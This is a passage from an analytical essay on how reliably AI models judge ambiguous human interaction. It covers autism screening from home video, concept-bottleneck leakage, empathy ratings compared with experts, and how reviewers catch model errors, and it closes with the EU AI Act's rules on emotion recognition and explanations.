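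The model also has discretion over which rows to write. Preschoolers ignore adults fairly often, and one clear lapse is enough to flag a child, yet ten of the 31 typical children scored zero in every run. Perhaps their parents made few bids for attention, or perhaps the model left out lapses it considered unimportant, a judgement made outside the formula. The age adjustment allows discretion too. Changing "certain" to "possible" keeps a stereotyped movement in the score but cuts its contribution from 1.838 to 0.46, enough to move a child from high risk to low.

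### Impressions that leak into the table

Researchers have studied this problem in concept bottleneck models. These networks first predict concepts that people can name, such as a bird's wing colour, and then use only those predictions to choose a label, such as the species. The design is meant to make the label explainable, but it fails if the concept predictions carry other information about the label, a problem called leakage.

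In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to estimate the probability that a handwritten digit was a 4 and the probability that it was a 5. The images contained no 4s or 5s, so the true answer to both questions was always no. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two probabilities. It should have been right half the time, but was right 69% of the time. The probabilities reflected how closely each digit resembled a 4 or a 5, so they contained some information about its shape.

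Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines this kind of leakage as

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

Here $C_i$ is the true value of a concept, $\hat{C}_i$ is the model's estimate of it, $Y$ is the label, and $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Leakage means the model's estimate reveals more about the label than the true value does.

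An event table leaves less room for leakage than a list of probabilities, because the formula uses only whether each feature is absent, possible or certain, but it may not prevent leakage entirely. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture more about the images than they expected. A VLM can also leak information through how it records borderline cases. Suppose it judges early on that a child is autistic, then records a brief glance away as "certain" avoidant eye contact and an excited wave as hand-flapping. The formula's score would then reflect that early judgement, despite the timestamps and weights.

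A correct verdict is weak evidence that the intermediate descriptions are correct. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, trained models to identify celebrities' gender from 39 other attributes, such as hair colour and glasses. One model learned the attributes from people's labels and the other from a small vision-language model's yes-or-no answers. Both scored 0.95 on gender, but on the attributes the first scored 0.75 and the second 0.51, where 1 is perfect. On a leakage scale from 0 to 1, the first scored 0.41 and the second 0.99. Both models predicted gender from graded attribute scores instead of yes-or-no answers, so an event table may leak less.

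*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a check that would suit the autism system. It replaces a model's concepts with the correct ones and measures accuracy again. If the label depends on what the concepts mean, accuracy should stay the same or rise. If accuracy falls, the model's version contained information beyond what the concepts mean. For the 43 children, experts who don't know the diagnoses could write their own tables and run them through the formula. Expert annotation takes about twice the length of a clip, so one expert could finish in four to nine hours.

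Asking about each feature in a separate request should also help, since it roughly halved the halo effect in Sunkavalli's essay scores. The autism system fills in its whole table in one request. Separate requests would cost more, and they wouldn't help if the same overall impression of the child affected every answer.

### Ratings that go to a trained classifier

Azizian and colleagues also kept the final decision outside the model, but they used classifiers trained on earlier clinical records instead of hand-set weights. Gemini rated each behaviour from 0 to 3, and a logistic regression based on five behaviours turned the ratings into a label. For the three best Gemini models, the regression's accuracy was within two points of the model's direct verdict. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the regression was much less accurate, at 72% compared with 82% for the direct verdict.

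Their instructions probably encouraged leakage, because the model had to answer all the questions in one request and give its best assessment even of behaviours that the video didn't clearly show. The most likely source for a rating of an unseen behaviour is the model's overall impression of the child. The newer system's rule about adult bids is an improvement here. Some ratings also contradicted the model's reasoning, and a formula would still use them. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash concluded that one two-year-old showed no signs of autism, then gave the child the most severe rating for social initiation in every run.

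Honarmand, Azizian and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the ratings themselves in *Fine-tuning a multimodal large language model for clinician-grade autism behavioral scoring*. They trained Gemini 2.5 Pro on 400 videos that clinicians had rated on 30 behaviours, then tested it on 99 other children, 49 of them autistic. Average weighted kappa with the clinicians rose from 0.40 to 0.56, and kappa for joint attention rose by 0.23.

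The model also became better at diagnosis, although its training never included the diagnoses. It identified 31 of the 49 autistic children, up from 16, while false alarms rose from 6 to 10 among the 50 other children. The researchers think the model learned to combine behaviours into a diagnosis by learning to score them as clinicians do. Alternatively, the clinicians' overall impressions may have influenced their ratings. A clinician who thinks a child is autistic may rate all 30 behaviours a little more severely, and a model trained on those ratings would learn that impression too.

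| Study | Children | Model's direct verdict | Formula or classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 43 | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Azizian and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 90.0% | 89.6% |
| Honarmand and colleagues, after training | 99 | 71.7% | 76.8% |

Accuracy seems to depend more on the footage than on the method. Before the extra training, Gemini 2.5 Pro's direct verdicts were 90% accurate on the YouTube videos but 61% on the 99 children in the later study.

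The 76.8% comes from the best of four classifiers, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It is a fixed rule, but nobody could work through it by hand as they could with the 1.66 above. Honarmand and colleagues say that the classifiers beat the direct verdict on every measure, but in their own figures one of the simpler regressions has a lower F1 score (which combines precision and recall) than the direct verdict, 0.67 compared with 0.69.

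Adjusting the weights may not add much either. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the judgements on each criterion the same and changed only how they were combined. In one comparison, a more elaborate weighting improved accuracy by just 0.27 points. That study concerned rubrics for judging AI answers, but its finding is consistent with these results. The main reason to use a formula is that people can check and correct it, though it may also improve accuracy.

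### The case for holistic judgement

Many clinicians would object that 11 features can't fully describe a child. An expert may distinguish a smile that comes slightly too late from a face that hardly moves, or notice that hand-flapping began when a birthday cake appeared. The formula treats the late smile and the still face as one feature with one weight, and it counts the flapping regardless of what triggered it. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), listing criteria lets judges ignore everything else, and judgements on different criteria can interfere with one another.

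Espinosa Zarlenga makes a similar argument about concept bottlenecks. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model limited to the listed ones will miss whatever the list leaves out. He therefore thinks some leakage is useful, as long as the model still responds properly when a person corrects its concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues tested the effect of a missing concept in an artificial task that depended on three. A network with only the true yes-or-no values of two concepts had an AUC of 0.875. A network with graded versions of the same two reached 0.999, because information about the third had leaked into them.

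Evidence from essay marking doesn't settle whether overall or itemised scoring is better. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found the closest agreement with human markers on a collection that used one overall score, but the collections also differed in other ways. In the study of 99 children, the clinicians' own overall verdicts were right 69.7% of the time, slightly less often than the trained model's. This shows that an expert's overall impression of a short clip is a poor standard for a formula to match. It isn't a fair test of clinical judgement, since clinicians don't normally diagnose autism from a video of about 90 seconds.

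The best reply to the objection is to let experts overrule the formula and to record when they do. An expert who disagrees with a score would write down the reason before learning the child's diagnosis. Researchers could then check whether the experts' scores were more accurate than the formula's. If experts improve the scores and keep mentioning late smiles, late smiles should become a separate feature with its own weight. If they improve the scores but can't say why, their judgement still has value. A model would need to pass the same test before anyone could credit it with the same instinct.

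## When an AI judgement of ambiguous interaction can be relied on

How much testing a model needs depends on what people will do with its output. A clinician who rewatches the video can tolerate mistakes that would be unacceptable in a decision about disability support. Depending on the use, people may rely on the model's observations, its judgements, or the reasons it gives.

| Use | What has to be right | Test that supports it |
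|---|---|---|
| Notes for a clinician to check | Observations | Questions about single cues, marked against people who watched the video without seeing the notes |
| Screening | Verdicts | Comparison with later diagnoses, separately for each group of children |
| Feedback to parents or teachers | Observations and reasons | Matched clips that differ in one cue, then a trial of whether the advice helps |
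| Decisions about benefits or jobs | Observations, verdicts and reasons | All of the above, plus swapped labels (such as income) and a scoring rule that people can inspect |

In Shi and Choo's study of pathologists, the model described gaze, action and vocalisation correctly in 81% of five-second segments. At that rate, notes on a 12-minute session would have errors in about 27 segments. A clinician who rewatches everything to find them saves no time, so she will probably check only the moments that matter most to her rating. That won't reveal a glance the model missed, because the glance won't be in the notes, so she should also watch a few stretches that the model described as uneventful.

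In screening, a specialist assesses every child the model flags, so a bad reason for flagging a child does limited harm unless it influences the specialist's judgement. The specialist doesn't assess the children the model misses, and the autism-screening system in the previous section missed more than a third of the autistic children.

Feedback is different because the advice usually follows from the stated reason. Suppose a model rates a clip Poor because the parent sounds tired, but explains the rating by saying that the child never looked up. The parent may then spend weeks working on eye contact.

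### Ratings of empathy

Experts agree much more on some social judgements than the pathologists did on joint attention. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) studied 200 written conversations in which one person offers another support with a problem. The conversations came from four collections, 50 from each, and each collection had its own set of questions, with 21 questions in total. Three experts, a varying number of crowdworkers and three models answered the questions. The three models gave similar ratings, and the main results come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw some labelled examples first. Newer models may do better.

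The table gives weighted kappas for four of the questions and the median kappa across all 21. The experts' column gives the middle kappa of the three pairs of experts, and the other columns compare Gemini and the crowdworkers with the median of the experts' ratings.

| Did the supporter... | Experts with each other | Gemini with experts | Crowdworkers with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ask questions and encourage elaboration? | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
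| give practical advice? | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| paraphrase to show understanding? | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| dismiss the other person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| *Median of 21 questions* | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Gemini's 0.60 was measured against the median of three expert ratings, which is a steadier target than the single ratings used for the experts' 0.58, so the slightly higher figure doesn't show that Gemini did better. If each expert's rating were a shared opinion plus independent random error, a fourth expert as good as the others would reach about 0.66 against that median. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) describes the models as almost level with experts, which seems fair.

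Gemini tended to do well where the experts agreed with each other. Agreement between experts reached 0.58 on ten questions, and on nine of those Gemini's agreement with the experts also reached 0.58. The experts agreed most about things a reader can point to, such as questions and advice, and less about whether the supporter had shown understanding.

Gemini did worst at judging whether a reply dismisses emotions, although the experts agreed moderately well on this question. Anyone using a model to catch harmful replies would need this question most, but they could not see the problem from the overall median.

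The crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. When one supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts called this dismissive because it treats a personal problem as something everyone has. One crowdworker agreed, but others saw it as validating emotions, encouraging elaboration or demonstrating understanding.

Yet experts may be the wrong standard for some purposes. In one collection, the people who had shared their problems also rated the replies. On six of nine scales, their ratings agreed better with the crowdworkers' (median 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that both groups inflated their ratings because generous ratings are more socially acceptable. Still, matching experts shows that a model can apply professional criteria, but it is weak evidence that the model can tell whether someone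 felt heard.

The study also doesn't show how Gemini reached its ratings, because nobody changed a phrase to see whether the ratings changed. On eight of those nine scales, an expert's ratings on other scales predicted over 90% of the variation, so a model might match them all using one overall impression.

### One expert, a consensus or a spread of views

The speech-language pathologists agreed so little about joint attention that a model that perfectly reproduced SLP3's judgements might be useless to SLP1 or SLP2. A model's developers therefore have to decide whose judgements it should reproduce.

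A model trained on one expert's labels has a single labelling policy to learn, and people can ask that expert about it. Such a model is suitable for notes the expert keeps for her own use, but anyone else who relies on it is treating one person's habits as the standard.

A consensus smooths out individual slips, but it can contradict itself. In this invented example, three experts agree that joint attention requires both a shared focus and an overt sign of sharing, but they see the clip differently:

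| | Shared focus? | Sign of sharing? | Joint attention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | yes | yes | yes |
| Expert B | yes | no | no |
| Expert C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A system that applies the rule to the majority view of each cue will answer yes, while one trained on the majority's verdicts will answer no. Both follow a consensus, so a researcher who reports agreement with "the experts" should specify whether they mean the experts' consensus on the cues or on the verdict.

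The third option is for the model to predict how experts would divide, for example that two in three would choose Strong. For the child with the toy aeroplane, the right prediction is one vote for each label. Researchers can test these predictions over many clips. Across the clips where the model gives Poor a one-third chance, about a third of the experts' votes should be for Poor.

That test is too easy on its own. Across all the segments, 26% of the pathologists' labels were Strong, 68% Moderate and 6% Poor, and a model could pass by predicting those shares for every clip, without using the clips at all. A useful model has to beat that constant forecast. Running one model several times is no substitute, because the variation between runs may be unrelated to what experts disagree about.

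A forecast of disagreement gives a clinician good reason to watch the clip again, but a benefits board must still either grant or refuse the benefit. In the Polish disability cases, physicians and psychologists tended to define basic needs differently. A forecast could reveal that split, but not which definition the law should use.

### What reaches the parents

In Shi and Choo's *More Than 1v1*, five families with children under three filmed themselves at home. A model described and rated each segment, and three pathologists with seven to nine years of experience reviewed the results and advised on what parents should see. The researchers then used this advice and four parent-coaching texts to build a version for parents, which they showed to the families.

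The pathologists wanted to remove labels such as "Poor", which they thought could hurt parents or mislead them without a clinician's explanation. They also asked for a softer tone and for therapeutic goals to be reworded as suggestions for everyday interaction. Parents found some of the resulting advice accurate but "textbook-like", and wanted it to reflect their child's temperament, mood and routines. One parent in *Adapting AI to the Moment* (2026), a separate study of AI support for conversations with children, also did not want the AI "to criticize me in a harsh tone".

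Shi and Choo describe their study as exploratory. They don't report how many mistakes the pathologists found, so we can't tell from the study how well expert review corrects a model. They recognise that too much softening could hide a real concern and delay treatment, and that experts might withhold things families want to know.

Rewording a label as a suggestion probably also makes mistakes harder for parents to spot. Suppose the model wrongly records that a child never looked up, and the parent receives only a suggestion to pause more often during play. She may remember the child looking up, but she can't see from the suggestion that the model recorded otherwise. Showing her the few seconds of video the suggestion is based on would let her check it without seeing the label.

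There is some evidence that AI feedback can improve how people communicate. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 participants offered support to a language model that played someone with a personal or workplace problem. Those who received personalised feedback moved closer to accepted standards of empathic communication than a control group or a group given general video-based feedback. However, the participants were adults writing messages, whereas feedback on a toddler's gaze also depends on the model detecting the gaze correctly.

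### Who bears the errors

A shortcut that works for most people fails for those who don't show the usual cues. In a related result, Huynh and colleagues found that models missed more responses between two children than between an adult and a child. Children who speak unclearly, or with an accent the software handles badly, are probably affected more by transcription errors like those in Prescott and colleagues' study, but that is an inference.

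The claim that reliance on head direction harms particular children is also an inference. A child whose headrest limits movement may look at a parent without turning. Another may have learned at home not to look adults in the eye, or may share interest by handing over a toy. A model that relies on a turned head or eye contact could rate all of them Poor. A human expert could do the same, as SLP2 did with the child with the aeroplane. But a study of probably neurotypical children can't show how often this happens to autistic children.

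Overall accuracy can hide a model's reliance on a cue that fails for some children. Suppose 100 children all share attention with a parent, but ten do so without turning their heads. A model that judges shared attention only by head turns would be 90% accurate overall but wrong about all ten of those children.

Ruling this out takes more children than many studies have. If a model makes no mistakes on $n$ children from a group, the upper 95% limit on its true error rate is

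$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If an AI judges ten children without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 children with no mistakes. The autism-screening study had only 12 autistic children. Published work may not offer much help, since 45% of the publications that Liu and colleagues reviewed don't mention ethics or risks.

### Whether a reviewer would notice

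Human review works as a safeguard only if the reviewer notices the AI's mistakes. Shi and Choo worry that parents will trust an analysis too much because it comes with timelines and tidy breakdowns, though they did not measure this.

The empathy study is a related reason to be cautious about untrained reviewers. In 48% of the conversations that the experts judged dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. A reviewer who sees validation in such a conversation is unlikely to correct a model that reports it too. But the crowdworkers rated the conversations from scratch, so the result doesn't show how people react to a model's reasons.

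A wrong reason is probably harder to catch than a wrong verdict, because a reviewer who agrees with the verdict has little cause to check the reason. Correct verdicts with poor reasons can be common. On Hu and colleagues' questions about when to step into an interaction, half of the correct answers came with badly supported rationales.

If a clinician changes 2% of the AI's notes, the model may be excellent or the clinician may have stopped paying attention, so the correction rate alone can't show whether review works. A clinic can test its reviewers by planting errors in some of the notes, then removing them before anything enters a child's record. Some notes should have a wrong rating, and others the right rating with a false reason, such as a glance that never happened. If reviewers caught 16 of 20 wrong ratings but only 5 of 20 false reasons, the clinic could put some trust in its reviewed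 ratings but not in the explanations.

The clinic should also have some reviewers rate the clips before they see the model's output. If reviewers who see the output first move towards the model's rating even when it is wrong, their agreement with the model is not an independent check.

### The European rules

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* quotes the rule, which has applied since 2 February 2025. The Act's preamble, reprinted by DATUREX GmbH, cites the imbalance of power in these settings and gives therapeutic systems as an example of an exemption.

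Official guidelines make a distinction much like the one between observation and judgement. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* reports that noting someone is smiling is not emotion recognition, but concluding that they are happy is. An AI system in a school that only records where pupils look would therefore seem to fall outside the ban. Joint attention is not an emotion either, but SLP3 judged it partly by emotional reciprocity, so a school would need to check its rubric for such criteria. About a year after the ban began, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action.

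Many other uses count as high-risk and must meet requirements on, for example, accuracy, bias and transparency. The Act's Annex III covers uses in education, employment and access to essential services (Arthur Cox, *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*). It also covers emotion recognition where that remains legal. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, which can include medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

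High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A disability board could therefore have until then to make an existing system comply.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, this right covers decisions that are based on the output of an Annex III system and have legal or similarly significant effects. A person who believes such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A screening tool that is high-risk only as a medical device would not be covered.

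It is unclear when people can start to use the right. The postponement doesn't mention Article 86, so the article seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems in Annex III, and the rules that classify those systems don't apply until December 2027.

To test whether an AI system's errors differ between disabled and non-disabled people, a developer needs sensitive data about them. The new European Union regulation also allows developers and users of AI systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, if other data won't do and they delete it afterwards. It doesn't require a clinic or board that uses a system to run these tests.

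### Whether reasons matter if verdicts are accurate

One objection is that a model's poor explanations may not matter if its verdicts are right more often than an expert's. Research on people gives this some support. One of Hoffman's two judges was highly predictable but misreported the weight given to each cue, and Goldberg explained when a simple formula predicts better than the clinician it copies. Clinicians also keep their jobs without having to prove that they understand their own judgement.

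For screening, the objection is mostly right. Later diagnoses can show whether the model's verdicts were correct, as long as researchers also follow up the children it cleared.

Measured accuracy is a weaker reason to rely on a model when the setting changes. In the hypothetical example at the start, the judgements of a model that relied on head direction matched the expert's well on ordinary footage but badly on footage of children in high chairs. The second clinic should have measured accuracy again, but each new test needs expert labels, and staff have to know which changes call for one. If they know that the model relies on head direction, they can see that high chairs call for a new test.

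To challenge a decision, people also need to know the reasons for it. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must allow people to challenge decisions effectively. Knowing that the system is right 86% of the time does little to help a family challenge the loss of its support.

Giving a family a false reason for a verdict could be worse than giving them none. Suppose a board's letter says that a child ignored her name, and the family proves that she had an ear infection that day. If something else drove the verdict, correcting this point will not change it. The board should correct the disputed fact and run the case again. If the verdict stays the same, that fact was not decisive, although it may have been one of several reasons that were each sufficient. If the verdict came from a fixed formula,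 the family could redo the calculation themselves.

The legal right may not guarantee this much. As it is worded, a board might comply by describing the AI's role and the criteria the AI cited, without testing whether those criteria affected its output. AlgoSoc also expects the right to have limited practical effect, partly because EU data protection law already contains an equivalent right.

The objection also assumes that there is a correct verdict to compare the model's with. When three pathologists give a clip three different labels, a model's "accuracy" depends on whose label the researchers choose. No later outcome can settle the Polish boards' question about basic needs either, so a model could match every past decision and still apply a definition that the family, or the legislature, would reject if they knew about it.
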